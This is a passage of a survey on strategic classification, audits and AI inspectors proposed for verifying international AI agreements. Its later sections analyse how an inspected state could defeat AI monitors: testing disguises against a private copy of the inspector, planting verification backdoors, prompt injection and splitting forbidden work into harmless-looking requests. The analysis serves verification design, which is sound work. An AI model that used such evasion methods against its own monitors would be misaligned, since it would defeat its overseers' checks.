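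### Neural networks

The 2020 theorem does not cover neural networks because their loss is not convex in their weights. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) avoided this problem by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions and not to its weights, so two networks that give the same predictions produce the same data. The loss then only has to be strongly convex in the prediction, as squared error is. If the data shift little enough, retraining converges to a stable set of predictions or to a small neighbourhood of one.

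The drawback is a stricter measure of how far the data shift. It divides the squared change in how often each kind of record occurs by how often that kind occurred before. If a kind of record has never occurred, its first appearance counts as an infinite shift. Mofakhami and colleagues have in mind people who make small edits to social media posts that a filter has rejected and then resubmit them. Those edits can meet the requirement that the shift be finite, but a state that invents a new kind of forged log does not.

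### Populations with a memory

In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) let the population's new data depend on its previous data as well as on the current model.

In one example from Brown and colleagues, the outcome in each round is 1 + *ε* × (the previous outcome) + *ε* × (the current forecast). Retraining sets the next forecast equal to the latest outcome, so each change in the forecast is 2*ε* times the one before. Without the memory term, *ε* × (the previous outcome), each change would be only *ε* times the one before. If *ε* is 0.6, the forecasts settle at 2.5 without memory but grow without limit with it. Memory therefore halves the sensitivity *ε* below which retraining settles, from 1 to ½. In general, Brown and colleagues require *ε*(1 + *β*/*γ*) to be below 1, whereas the 2020 theorem requires only *εβ*/*γ* to be below 1 (*β* is the smoothness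 of the loss and *γ* its minimum curvature).

They also studied groups that hear about new models at different speeds. Their simulation used three copies of the credit data from the 2020 experiments, with each copy reacting to a model one round older than the previous copy's. Over the first ten rounds, the best-informed group received about 2.4 per cent more favourable predictions than the worst-informed. Waiting for every group to catch up before retraining narrowed the gap only to about 2.1 per cent.

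Memory matters for inspections because a state that has written software to forge power logs for one version of an inspector still has that software when the next version arrives. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed reaction rule exists, let alone measure its sensitivity.

### Who leads when both sides adapt

People sometimes plan ahead, unlike the population in that model, which only remembers. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of ride-hailing drivers who logged off together so that the app would register a shortage and raise its prices, then logged back on. They gave up some fares to get a better response from the algorithm.

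Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order of play depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers tailor their emails to it, and the filter leads, as in the 2016 model. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, spammers have to consider how the filter will react to the new emails, and the spammers lead. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, play approaches the Stackelberg solution in which the slower side moves first.

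Both sides can do better when the classified parties lead. Suppose an institution predicts an outcome from one feature whose correct weight is 1, and everybody can raise that feature by up to 2 points. If the institution leads, it cuts the weight to 0.2. Everybody then raises the feature by the full 2 points, which raises their prediction by 0.4. If the parties lead, they raise the feature by only 1 point, because going further would make the institution lower the weight too much. The institution sets the weight at 0.5, so their prediction rises by 0.5. The institution's avoidable loss also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25.

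This example depends on a formula without a constant term. An ordinary regression has one and could use it to subtract a shift that everyone makes. But Zrnic and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression. When only undeserving parties alter their features, neither side is worse off if the parties lead. In simulations, both sides were strictly better off when there were many undeserving parties and they could change their features a lot.

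An agreement would probably require every party to consent to a new version of the inspector, while a state with a copy could test forgeries against it daily. The inspector would therefore lead, and the state would respond, for as long as one version was in use. Over several versions the state could become the leader, because the records it submits now may become training data for the next version.

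### Just above the old limit

Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that retraining can fail once the feedback factor *εβ*/*γ* reaches 1, but they left open whether a better method could still find a stable model. In January 2026 Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete when the factor is just above 1. PPAD-complete problems are the hardest in PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution certainly exists but nobody knows a fast general way to find it. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, the usual equilibrium in games without commitment.

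Their construction starts from any continuous map *T* with a fixed point that is hard to find. When the institution deploys a model *x*, the population produces data at the point

(1 − *λ*)*x* + *λT*(*x*),

where *λ* is a small number. With squared error, retraining returns exactly this point, so *x* is stable only if *T*(*x*) = *x*. The data mostly repeat the model, with a slight push from *T*, which keeps the feedback factor barely above 1. The smaller *λ* is, the more precise the answer must be for the problem to remain hard. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that any method that learns only by deploying a model and seeing what retraining returns can need exponentially many deployments as the number of parameters grows.

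These are worst cases, and a state trying to pass its inspection may never respond in such a contrived way. A fast method exists when the factor exceeds 1 by only a tiny amount relative to the precision required.

Finding a local optimum in strategic classification is PLS-hard. PLS (polynomial local search) is a family of problems in which one can quickly check whether a small change is an improvement. The improvements must eventually run out, but that may take exponentially many steps. The proof encodes the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that the links between the groups have as much total weight as possible. Accepting a set of features puts the corresponding node in one group, and rejecting it puts the node in the other.

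Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a stable classifier is PPAD-hard in a version of the 2016 game where Jury also sets the costs of changing features, for example through audits or sanctions. They suspect that the basic game may be easier, but its difficulty remains an open question.

### Stability on average

A month later, *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reported a much more encouraging result. It considers a random choice among many models instead of looking for a single stable model. The method uses regret, the total loss over *T* rounds minus the loss that the best single model would have had on the same cases. A no-regret algorithm is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever cases arise. If the loss is suitably convex, two examples are gradient descent, which adjusts a model by small steps,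 and retraining on the whole history of data.

They proved that if an institution runs such an algorithm for *T* rounds and then picks one of the *T* models at random, the resulting mixture is stable up to an error of regret/*T*. On average over the data that those models produced, no single model would have done better by more than that amount. The proof compares the loss on each case that turned up with the expected loss. The two differ only by chance, and the difference averages out because the algorithm chose its model before the case appeared, which leaves only the regret. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond, so it allows jumps and strong feedback.

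When a forecast prevents what it predicts, ordinary retraining alternates between 1 and 0. Retraining on the whole history, starting from a forecast of 1, instead gives 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, which approaches the optimum of ½. The party still violates in every other period, because half the forecasts fall slightly short of the ½ needed to bring inspectors.

The January and February results are compatible because the hardness proof is about finding a single model that best fits the data it produces, and the mixture need not contain such a model. In this example, none exists. Similarly, in game theory, Nash equilibria can be hard to find, but simple no-regret learning reaches a weaker kind of equilibrium that allows the players' choices to be correlated.

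The guarantee becomes useful only after many rounds. For squared error on forecasts between 0 and 1, with retraining on the whole history, the bound on the error is about 0.15 after 30 rounds, which is large given that a constant forecast of ½ never has a squared error above 0.25. The bound falls to about 0.003 after 3,000 rounds, but no inspector of states will have that many. The standard no-regret guarantees also require convexity, and a neural network's loss is not convex.

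Stability also does not imply a good outcome. Perdomo proved that forecasts can match outcomes on average, even within every subgroup checked, and still have the highest possible performative risk. For example, if forecasts are completely self-fulfilling, an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces, so every forecast is stable. But a forecast of ½ has a squared error of ¼, the worst available, while forecasts of 0 and 1 are always exactly right.

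### The signals that retraining keeps

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that even when feedback is strong, a model can learn about more than its own influence if part of the outcome does not depend on the model. On a video site, for example, how long people watch a video depends on its quality and on how prominently the site displays it, which depends on the site's own prediction.

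In the simplest version, the average outcome is *αf** + *βh*, where *f** is the stable signal (here, quality), *h* is the deployed prediction, and *α* and *β* are their strengths. Retraining with squared error makes this the next prediction, which grows without limit if *β* is above 1. Adding a penalty of *δ* times the squared prediction changes the next prediction to

(*αf** + *βh*)/(1 + *δ*).

This converges whenever the size of *β* is less than 1 + *δ*, and the limit is *αf**/(1 + *δ* − *β*). The final model is a multiple of the stable signal, so it ranks the videos correctly by quality, although its predicted watch times may be far off.

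*β* would often be negative for an inspector, because violators hide whatever the inspector relies on. In the earlier example of the power rhythm, the signal had a strength of 0.2 and the feedback was −0.2. If the feedback were −1.5, ordinary retraining would move the weight from 0.2 to −0.1, then to 0.35, and the swings would keep growing. With a penalty of *δ* = 1 on the squared weight, the weight settles at about 0.057. The inspector still treats the rhythm as a sign of a violation, but predicts that 55.7 per cent of sites with the rhythm are violators when the true share is 61.4 per cent.

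That is a serious limitation for a pass-or-fail verdict, which depends on the absolute number. The ranking can also fail if feedback is stronger for some cases than for others, because retraining then rescales each case by a different factor. This would happen if some states were better at disguise than others. If a state can remove a signal completely, retraining has no signal left to use.

Hardt also considers language models trained on a mixture of real text and text generated by earlier models. With ample data, the model eventually converges to the real distribution if any fixed share of the text is real. The same calculation would apply to an inspector whose makers used its past verdicts as labels for new records. If independent investigators correctly labelled a random tenth of the records each round, the initial error would shrink by a tenth per round and fall below a tenth of its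 original size after 22 rounds. This assumes that the investigators can determine the truth and that the inspected party does not respond to each new version.

### A state that remembers and plans

Farina and Perdomo extended their result to data that can depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. Taken literally, the extended result covers a single government that remembers every inspection and plans years ahead. A no-regret algorithm still produces a sequence of models that no fixed model would have beaten, on average, on the data that arose.

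Suppose a state intends to carry out one forbidden training run in four years. A smooth power draw would hide the run's rhythm, but it would also look odd beside the state's other records. So the state starts smoothing the power draw of all its legitimate runs now, at a cost of 0.2 a year. The inspector's makers retrain it each year on these records, and it correctly learns that a smooth draw is normal for this state. After three years the state has spent 0.6 and its forbidden run looks like all the others, so the state gains if the run is worth more than 0.6 to it.

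A model of a population with a fixed reaction would not predict this behaviour, because the state already passes its inspections and gains no immediate benefit from smoothing the legitimate runs. The regret guarantee doesn't protect the inspector either. If the state submits 39 legitimate runs and one forbidden run with identical features, any fixed model that flagged the forbidden run would also have flagged the other 39. The inspector that passed all 40 therefore has no regret, although it missed the only violation. Regret compares models on the same data and leaves out how the state would have behaved under a different inspector.

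In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that influence both the sample they learn from and the population they later judge. In their worst case, the sample makes the model's predictions come true and the population then makes them false. They also find that the more a model changes behaviour, the weaker the guarantee that lessons from the sample will carry over. A state could similarly comply throughout a trial and violate afterwards, so successful trial inspections would be weak evidence that it was not planning to do so. The theory assumes that behaviour changes continuously with the model, but a state could switch from compliance to violation without any change in the inspector.

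The inspector's makers could train it on simulated violations instead of records from the parties it inspects. An inspected state could then no longer shape later versions through its submissions. But the state would still remember which forgeries had worked, and could keep improving them if the makers left the inspector unchanged for years.

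## Audits and penalties added to the classifier, 2021 to 2026

A classifier uses only the features that a party chose to report, no matter how often its makers retrain it. The institution that uses it can also check whether some of those features are true. In this literature, an audit is a costly check of a reported feature, with a penalty if the report was false. Lenders verify incomes in this way, and tax authorities inspect companies' accounts.

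Ebrahimi and Franceschetti use the example of a lender that scores applicants on three features to show what a classifier can do without audits. Applicants can honestly raise their income or fake it, earn a credential but not forge it, and fake their assets. When all three features have a weight of 1, an applicant one point short of passing fakes assets, because gaining the point that way costs 0.2, compared with 0.3 for faking income and 0.6 for earning the credential.

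The lender can discourage this by giving assets less weight. At a third of the current weight, the applicant has to fake three times as much, which costs 0.6, at least as much as earning the credential. The weight on income would have to fall by half for the same reason. But both features help predict repayment among honest applicants, so the lender loses information, and large savings count for less in honest applicants' scores. The other remedy is to raise the threshold, but this works only if the scale extends far enough above it, and it makes some honest applicants fake points too.

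An audit avoids both problems in the running example. Suppose an operator caught faking loses the pass, worth 2, and incurs a penalty of 8. The inspecting side can leave the threshold at 5 if it catches fakes with probability 0.2. A violator just below 5 gains at most 2 by faking and has an expected loss of 2, so it has no incentive to fake. Complying operators pass with honest records, and the social burden is zero.

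### Which reports to check

Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, studied agencies that allocate help such as housing for homeless people. An agency knows some facts about each applicant from government records, and the applicant reports the rest. Applicants lose nothing by lying unless an audit exposes them. They proved that without audits, a deterministic scoring rule gets truthful answers only if it ignores every self-reported feature.

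If the agency can run only a limited number of audits, it should first sort the reports by what it already knows. Some must be true, some must be false, and the rest are suspicious because the applicant might have lied to pass. For example, the agency might know the size of a data centre's electricity connection. If the connection is too small for a forbidden training run, the agency doesn't need to audit logs that show no such run. Logs that show more calculations than the site's chips could perform must be false.

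If everyone above a threshold passes, the best policy is to audit any report that must be false and to give all suspicious reports the same chance of an audit. No lie is harder to tell than another, so if auditors checked one kind of suspicious report less often, liars would switch to it. If passing is worth 1 and the fine is 4, a liar who is caught ends up 5 worse off than one who isn't, so a one-in-five chance of an audit removes the gain from lying. Ten audits are then enough for fifty suspicious reports.

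Auditing only the records that an AI inspector flags as unusual is risky. A party with a copy of the inspector would forge records that the inspector does not flag, and those would never be audited.

Sorting the reports is NP-hard in general, and calculating how much incentive to lie remains is harder still. Even with two applicants, that calculation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a difficult puzzle. Simulation can still estimate this incentive well if the agency can easily find the worst true features consistent with what it knows about each applicant.

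### Audits that favour improvement

Applicants in that model can only lie or tell the truth. In *Incentivizing Recourse through Auditing in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Chen and colleagues (2023) also let them improve, for example by paying off debt before applying for a credit card. The best policy is to audit all accepted reports with equal probability, whether the bank wants profit or wants as many people as possible to improve, because the bank loses money on people who fake but not on people who improve. The bank can also choose whom to audit without knowing how hard it is for applicants to improve, which is useful for an inspector with little idea how hard compliance is for a rival.

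The bank can spend part of its audit budget on making improvement cheaper. In one example, spending *b* on subsidies divides the cost of improvement by *b* + 1. With a budget of 11, the best split is 5 for subsidies and 6 for audits. Compared with spending the whole budget on audits, this split more than triples the highest cost, before the subsidy, at which people still prefer improvement to faking. The result assumes that everyone values a pass equally.

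Estornell, Chen and colleagues also simulated responses on four public data sets, two of them about credit. The fines people paid were highest at moderate levels of auditing, because most liars escape when audits are rare and few people lie when audits are common. A record of catching no one could therefore belong to a very effective inspector or a useless one.

### The price of a fake

In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, the institution chooses the penalty and a separate detection probability for each feature that people can fake. This probability, *p*, covers both the chance of a check and the chance that the check succeeds. The stakes, Δ, are the payoff from passing minus the payoff from getting caught. In the lending example, passing is worth 1, failing 0 and getting caught −1, so Δ is 2.

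If costs are linear, the price of passing by faking a feature is

(missing points × cost per unit ÷ weight) + *p*Δ.

The applicant compares this price for each feature with the 0.6 that the credential costs.

| Detection probability for both features | Price of faking income | Price of faking assets | What the applicant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3 | 0.2 | Fakes assets |
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.3 | Fakes assets |
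| 15% | 0.6 | 0.5 | Fakes assets |
| 20% | 0.7 | 0.6 | Is indifferent between faking assets and earning the credential |
| 40% | 1.1 | 1.0 | Earns the credential |

Let *D* be the amount an applicant saves by faking a feature instead of improving it. The applicant has nothing to gain by faking when *p*Δ is at least *D*, which is the deterrence condition from inspection games applied to one feature. Faking income saves 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the minimum detection probability is 0.3/2, or 15 per cent. Faking assets saves 0.4, so the minimum is 0.4/2, or 20 per cent. The lender has to meet both minimums, because if it audits assets at 20 per cent but leaves income at 5 per cent, the applicant fakes income at a cost of 0.3 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.4.

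In practice the lender should go slightly above these minimums. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) assume that people who are indifferent do whatever is worst for the institution. In their example, everyone lies if the detection probability is below 25 per cent and everyone tells the truth if it is above. At exactly 25 per cent people are indifferent, and the institution's payoff could be as low as 0.25, while just above 25 per cent it is almost 1.875.

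An applicant whose costs stay the same fakes under a 5 per cent audit rate and improves under a 40 per cent rate. How easily people can game a feature therefore depends on both the feature and how the institution checks it.

The institution can also combine audits with a change in the weights. Halving the weight on assets doubles the cost of faking them to 0.4, which reduces the saving to 0.2 and the required detection probability to 10 per cent. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that, with linear costs, the classifier affects the audit problem only through how much people save by faking and whether those who improve really become qualified.

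These results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that improving costs no more than a pass is worth, which is 1. If it costs more, the minimums rise to 35 per cent for income and 40 per cent for assets, and an applicant who stops faking gives up instead of improving. The second is that the chance of detection depends on which features someone fakes and not on how much. If small fakes are harder to detect, an applicant can benefit from splitting a fake across features. Suppose the chance of detection grows with the square of the fake, and faking a whole point through one feature gives a 40 per cent chance. Faking half a point through each of two features that cost the same to fake then gives a 10 per cent chance for each, or 19 per cent overall.

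### How much to audit, and where

An institution that pays for its audits may do best to tolerate some gaming. Suppose that faking saves everyone 0.4, and that the loss if caught varies evenly across people from 1 to 5. Each person deterred is worth 1 to the institution, and audits cost it 2.5 times the detection probability per would-be faker. The best detection probability is then 20 per cent, which deters the three quarters of people who would lose more than 2. Doubling it would deter the rest, but would add 0.5 per would-be faker to the cost and only 0.25 to the benefit.

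A lender can tolerate that result. In an agreement between states, however, the undeterred parties would be those with the least to fear from getting caught, probably the most powerful, and a single forbidden project might defeat the agreement's purpose.

If each party has only one way to fake, the institution should put its next audit where it will deter the most additional gaming, which may not be on the feature that parties can fake by the largest amount. The problem becomes much harder if parties have several ways to fake and the total amount of auditing is capped.

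Suppose each party can fake through either of two features, and the institution must audit both at 50 per cent to deter that party. The cap allows audits at that rate on only three features. If one party can use features A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C, auditing A, B and C deters all three. Auditing three features deters nobody if no party can use more than one of them. With many features and parties, finding the best set is NP-hard, because it is equivalent to finding the group of a given size in a network with the most links between its points. If the institution instead pays for each audit, has no cap and values only deterrence, a fast method can find the best audit policy.

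The calculation would be manageable for an agreement with a few parties and kinds of record. But auditing one way of gaming the rules would still achieve little if a party had another that was easier than complying.

Audits also flag some honest applicants by mistake. Suppose half of all applicants are qualified, the stakes are 2, and the unqualified can only pass by faking, at a cost of 0.2. To deter them, the lender must catch fakers 40 per cent of the time. Suppose it also wrongly flags honest applicants a tenth as often as it catches fakers. Just below 40 per cent, the lender judges 68 per cent of applicants correctly, including the fakers it catches. At 40 per cent, accuracy rises to 98 per cent because the unqualified stop applying. Beyond that, more auditing only flags more honest applicants, and accuracy falls to 95 per cent at the maximum. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that both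 accuracy and social welfare peak at the lowest level of auditing that deters faking, as long as deterrence is worthwhile. With higher stakes or more false alarms, honest applicants eventually stop applying.

### Detection or punishment

Only the product of the detection probability *p* and the stakes Δ affects whether people fake, so a lender that doubled the stakes could halve the detection probability without changing their behaviour. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) had already let the inspector choose the punishment as well as how to allocate inspections. Its motivating examples were hospitals and banks that guard personal data. Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never hurts an institution that commits to its audits, because the institution can audit less and get the same behaviour.

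Ebrahimi and Franceschetti reach a less reassuring conclusion because they count the harm to people who are wrongly accused, which they assume grows faster than the penalty. The table uses an example in which this harm is half the square of the stakes, faking saves 0.4, half the population is honest, false alarms are a tenth as frequent as detections, and auditing costs 0.05 times the detection probability. It compares the best choice for society with the choice of an institution that ignores this harm and may raise the stakes up to 8.

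| | Best for society | Best for the institution |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | 2 | 8 |
| Detection probability | 20% | 5% |
| Share of people wrongly accused | 1% | 0.25% |
| Harm to each of them | 2 | 32 |

Both choices deter faking, but under one the institution accuses a quarter as many honest people and does sixteen times as much harm to each, so the total harm is four times as great. In this version of the model, the best stakes for society do not depend on how much people save by faking. If faking becomes more tempting, the institution should detect more of it and keep the penalty the same. This reasoning would apply more strongly between states, where punishing an innocent government could start a serious conflict.

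These results assume that the institution commits to its audits. Without that commitment, inspection-game theory predicts that heavier penalties reduce inspections but not violations. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) cites laboratory experiments in which heavier punishment reduced inspections, but offenders also responded to it more than the theory predicts. Penalties may therefore deter violations a little even when the institution cannot commit to audits.

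### Penalties on a state

A regulator can often impose a penalty that is large compared with a firm's gain. Das and colleagues cite China's fines for unlicensed exports, which are five to ten times the illicit turnover. If the turnover is the exporter's whole gain, a detection probability of 10 to 20 per cent is enough to make the expected fine equal the gain. In their model, Das and colleagues assume that the penalty is always at least as large as the gain from lying.

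Nobody can simply fine a powerful state, and the other parties may not act on a finding against it. Suppose the applicant in the lending example is a state that keeps its pass and pays nothing unless the other parties act. If it puts the chance that they will act at one half, the stakes fall from 2 to 1, and the required detection probabilities double to 30 and 40 per cent. If it puts the chance at one tenth, the stakes are only 0.2. Faking assets then costs at most 0.4 even if detection is certain, so no amount of auditing makes complying the better choice. The Ecuadorian companies that ignored their tax notices were in much the same position.

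Where the parties cannot raise the penalty, they could make compliance cheaper. If complying cost 0.4 instead of 0.6, the original minimums of 15 and 20 per cent would fall to 5 and 10 per cent. This could work if the main expense is installing meters or keeping records, but would hardly work if the main loss is the forbidden project itself. In that case, audits might lead a government to violate openly or leave the agreement, which would at least warn the others.

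### Access to the truth

Most of these models assume that an audit reveals whether a report was true. A regulator can often check a firm's report by demanding documents. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether an AI company has removed particular people's data from a trained model. It assumes that the auditor knows the facts it needs about the trained model and the data, and suggests that these could come from registries under the EU's AI Act and investigative powers under EU data protection law. An auditor has such powers over a state only to the extent that the state has accepted them.

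An audit in this sense has to use something the state does not control, such as a sealed meter or a sample of calculations that somebody else repeats. An AI inspector that reads more of the state's own records is not carrying out such an audit, because the state could have forged those records too. When the check is outside the state's control, the state gains much less from knowing how the inspector works. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti already assume that everybody knows the detection probabilities, and a copy of the inspector's weights does not help a state alter a sealed meter. But if the AI inspector itself decides whether a report is false, *p* has to be the probability that it detects the best forgery the state can find, because its average detection rate on past forgeries could be far too high.

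### Routes that nobody has listed

A party fakes through whichever route costs it least, and the auditor has no chance of detecting a route it does not know about. Suppose the applicant in the lending example discovers a third trick, which costs 0.5. Once the lender audits income and assets at 20 per cent, the new trick costs less than earning the credential, and auditing those two features more heavily does not change that. Unknown routes also undermine the method that Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik use to sort reports. A site that seems to have too little electricity for a forbidden run would escape all audits, even if it had an undeclared generator.

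Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated firms that repeatedly report a figure to a regulator. Their five ways of misreporting include giving an out-of-date figure, choosing the most flattering definition and shrinking the sample behind the figure. The last works because an auditor allows a wider margin of error for a smaller sample. For a reported rate of 50 per cent, the margin is about 3 percentage points with 1,000 cases and about 10 with 100, so an exaggeration of 5 points passes only with the smaller sample. A minimum sample size prevents this, but only if somebody has anticipated the tactic. They acknowledge that their list is not exhaustive, and in their simulations the auditor always knows the true figure.

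An inspector can guard against unknown methods of cheating with checks that would expose a violation however it was disguised. An informant inside a forbidden project might provide such a check. In the lending example, even a forgery that cost nothing would save the applicant only 0.6, so a general check that succeeded at least 30 per cent of the time would deter it. The inspector would not need to know how the forgery worked, but would still need a good estimate of the stakes and of what compliance costs the applicant.

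## AI inspectors in proposals for verifying agreements, 2024 to 2026

Proposals for verifying AI agreements have begun to include AI inspectors, usually alongside meters, human inspectors and informants. The proposals differ widely in how much the inspected party would know about the inspector.

### A bot built together and a classifier kept hidden

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, published by Scher and Thiergart in November 2024, describes a jointly built "evaluations bot" that would test models where governments would hesitate to let foreigners do so. Finding out what a model can do may require direct access to its weights, repeated experiments and some retraining. The bot would do this work in a data centre that both countries trust and report only a result that reveals no secrets. Scher and Thiergart rated AI work of this kind as moderately feasible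 within one to four years, but warned that the models would have to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to abandon its rules.

A party that helped build an AI inspector would know the inspector and might also have sabotaged it. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out that rivals who develop verification tools together could secretly insert "verification backdoors" and then feign compliance. A party with a backdoor would not need to search for a forgery that passes. The paper also gives the main argument for developing the tools together, which is that both sides are more likely to trust and use them.

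By contrast, Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the workings of another inspector secret. One country would write a classifier to detect forbidden uses, and the other would have to run it on everything going into and out of its deployed models. The second country would not see how the classifier worked or what it decided, which would make it harder to design queries that get past it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives a similar reason for hiding the tests in a model evaluation.

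Scher and Thiergart think this classifier could be useful even if it missed most forbidden queries, because a serious violation takes many queries and the discovery of even one would have significant consequences. If the classifier recognises only 1 per cent of forbidden queries and its misses are independent, it has a 99.996 per cent chance of flagging at least one of a thousand.

They estimate that such a classifier would take one to two years to develop, since AI companies already run similar filters. It would be harder to ensure that every query went through it, to check flagged queries without exposing secrets, and to persuade a state to let hidden code read its most sensitive data.

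### Six layers

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, and external sensors such as power meters. The others are national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. Each layer, if fully built, is supposed to verify compliance without the others.

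The AI inspector has a supporting role. The technical layers depend partly on re-running samples of the work that a party says its chips did. A party could defeat this with code that, for example, loads results calculated in advance. It could also declare programs full of useless calculations to account for chips that were really doing something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that a capable AI model could look for such tricks in the code and data. They would use secure computing environments to keep the inspector's weights from the inspected party.

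They would also use simpler checks. For example, training code might have to follow a standard structure, with one function that makes predictions, another that calculates how to adjust the weights and a third that adjusts them. This would leave a party fewer places to hide a trick, as a single prescribed record format would.

Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology. But Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the three technical layers until substantial further research is done. They note that many of the devices have not yet been built or stress-tested.

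### Sealing the evidence first

AI inspectors have a larger role in a 2026 working draft. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, separates the collection of evidence from its examination:

1. Simple devices on the data centre's network cables calculate a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short code that identifies a piece of data without revealing it, and any change to the data would change the hash. The inspecting side receives only the hashes, while the inspected party keeps the data.
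2. Later, the inspecting side picks some of the hashes at random. The party must then load the matching data into an isolated group of computers inside its own facility.
3. This group has at least three sets of computers, one trusted by the inspected party, one by the inspecting side and one by a third party. Each set checks the data against the hashes and repeats the original calculation.
4. Inspection software then looks for violations. Where this takes judgement, inspector agents (AI models that can work through a record in several steps) could do it.
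5. The sets of computers compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree.

Cankaya makes the worst-case assumption that the inspected party is a government that colludes with all its companies and has some of the best hackers in the world. The hardest violation to catch is the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Repeating the calculation confirms that the model produced the recorded outputs, so the party cannot doctor the record afterwards. It has to disguise the work itself, perhaps by splitting a forbidden project into requests that look harmless. This probably takes more effort than forging a log, but only the inspector agent's judgement would expose it.

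Cankaya does not specify what inspection software to use or how much of it the party would see. But as a safeguard against leaks, the party's own computers have to reach the same verdict as the others. They would therefore apparently have to run the same inspector, which would give the party a working copy of it.

Parts of this system already exist. The operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 devices to tap and record its network traffic, and Cankaya has shown on a small language model that software can reproduce a calculation exactly. Hausenloy and Li built an early inspector agent from Anthropic's Claude that used readings such as power and temperature to judge whether chips were training a model or running one. In another early inspector, *Agentic Witnessing*, a language model reads private files and can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

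The isolated auditing centre is still only a design, and Cankaya asks readers how to install and power it securely. The draft also lists as an open question how well inspector agents can withstand adversaries, including prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material the agents read).

| AI inspector | What the inspected party would know | How much exists |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations bot | The whole design | The idea |
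| Hidden classifier | Its purpose, but not how it works or what it decides | Similar commercial filters |
| Model that reads code and data | Its role, but not its weights | Models that can read code, but not the full secure system around them |
| Inspector agents for sealed records | Probably the whole program | Early demonstrations, but not the auditing centre |

### How many records to check

In Cankaya's proposal, the inspecting side chooses its sample after the inspected party has sealed its records. The party therefore has to act before it knows the sample, as von Stengel's roulette wheel requires. It cannot behave well only when it will be checked, as some American counties did when they knew the dates of air pollution measurements.

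If a fraction *p* of the records contain violations and every check of such a record finds the violation, the probability that *n* checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 1 per cent of records contain violations, 300 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the site has a million records or a billion. If only one record in a thousand contains a violation, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 3,000 checks.

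A check that only compares data with a hash can reasonably be assumed never to fail, but an AI model's judgement is much less reliable. With a detection rate of *s*, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *ps*)^*n*. If the party adapts to the inspector and reduces *s* to 5 per cent, the probability that 300 checks catch a violation, at a violation rate of 1 per cent, falls from 95 to about 14 per cent.

The effect on deterrence can be worse. In the earlier example from inspection games, deterrence required a 10 per cent chance of catching a violation, so an inspector with a detection rate of 0.5 had to inspect with a probability of 0.2. At a detection rate of 0.05, the required probability would be 2, so even inspecting every time would not deter a violation.

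That example allowed the inspector only one look at each violation, but the inspector gets more chances when a violation leaves traces in many records. Even the reduced detection probability of 14 per cent is above the 10 per cent needed to deter this party, and about 6,000 checks would bring it back to 95 per cent. Reading 6,000 records would be a minor expense for a large site. In one of Cankaya's illustrations, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles about 17 billion requests a day.

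### Private copies

Checking more records helps only if the inspector has an independent chance of detecting each forbidden record. A party with a copy of the inspector would disguise every forbidden record in one way that had already worked on the copy, and the real inspector would probably miss them all. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the real inspector differs enough from the copy to recognise the disguise. The table compares this case with one in which the inspector has a separate 5 per cent chance of detecting each forbidden record, again with violations in 1 per cent of the records.

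| How the inspector performs | Caught with 300 checks | Caught with 6,000 checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises every forbidden record | 95% | Almost 100% |
| Recognises each forbidden record with a 5% chance | 14% | 95% |
| Has a 5% chance of recognising the disguise at all | 4.8% | 5% |

In the last row, no amount of sampling reaches the 10 per cent needed for deterrence. The same calculation would apply to the party in Scher and Thiergart's scheme if it obtained the hidden classifier, because a thousand forbidden queries that all use one tested disguise do not give the classifier a thousand independent chances to detect a violation.

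In the draft, Cankaya acknowledges that a party could secretly test attacks on a replica and use only the reliable ones, but argues that the party would still have to defeat every layer of the system at once, on every attempt. Harack and colleagues give an example of why layers help. If a party has a 20 per cent chance of evading one mechanism and a 5 per cent chance of evading another, and the two are independent, its chance of evading both is 1 per cent.

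This argument is strong when a party has to make its first attempt on the real system. It is weaker when the party can rehearse privately, because the sampling formula then favours the party. If one disguise in a hundred would get past both mechanisms, a party that tests 300 independent designs on replicas has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works.

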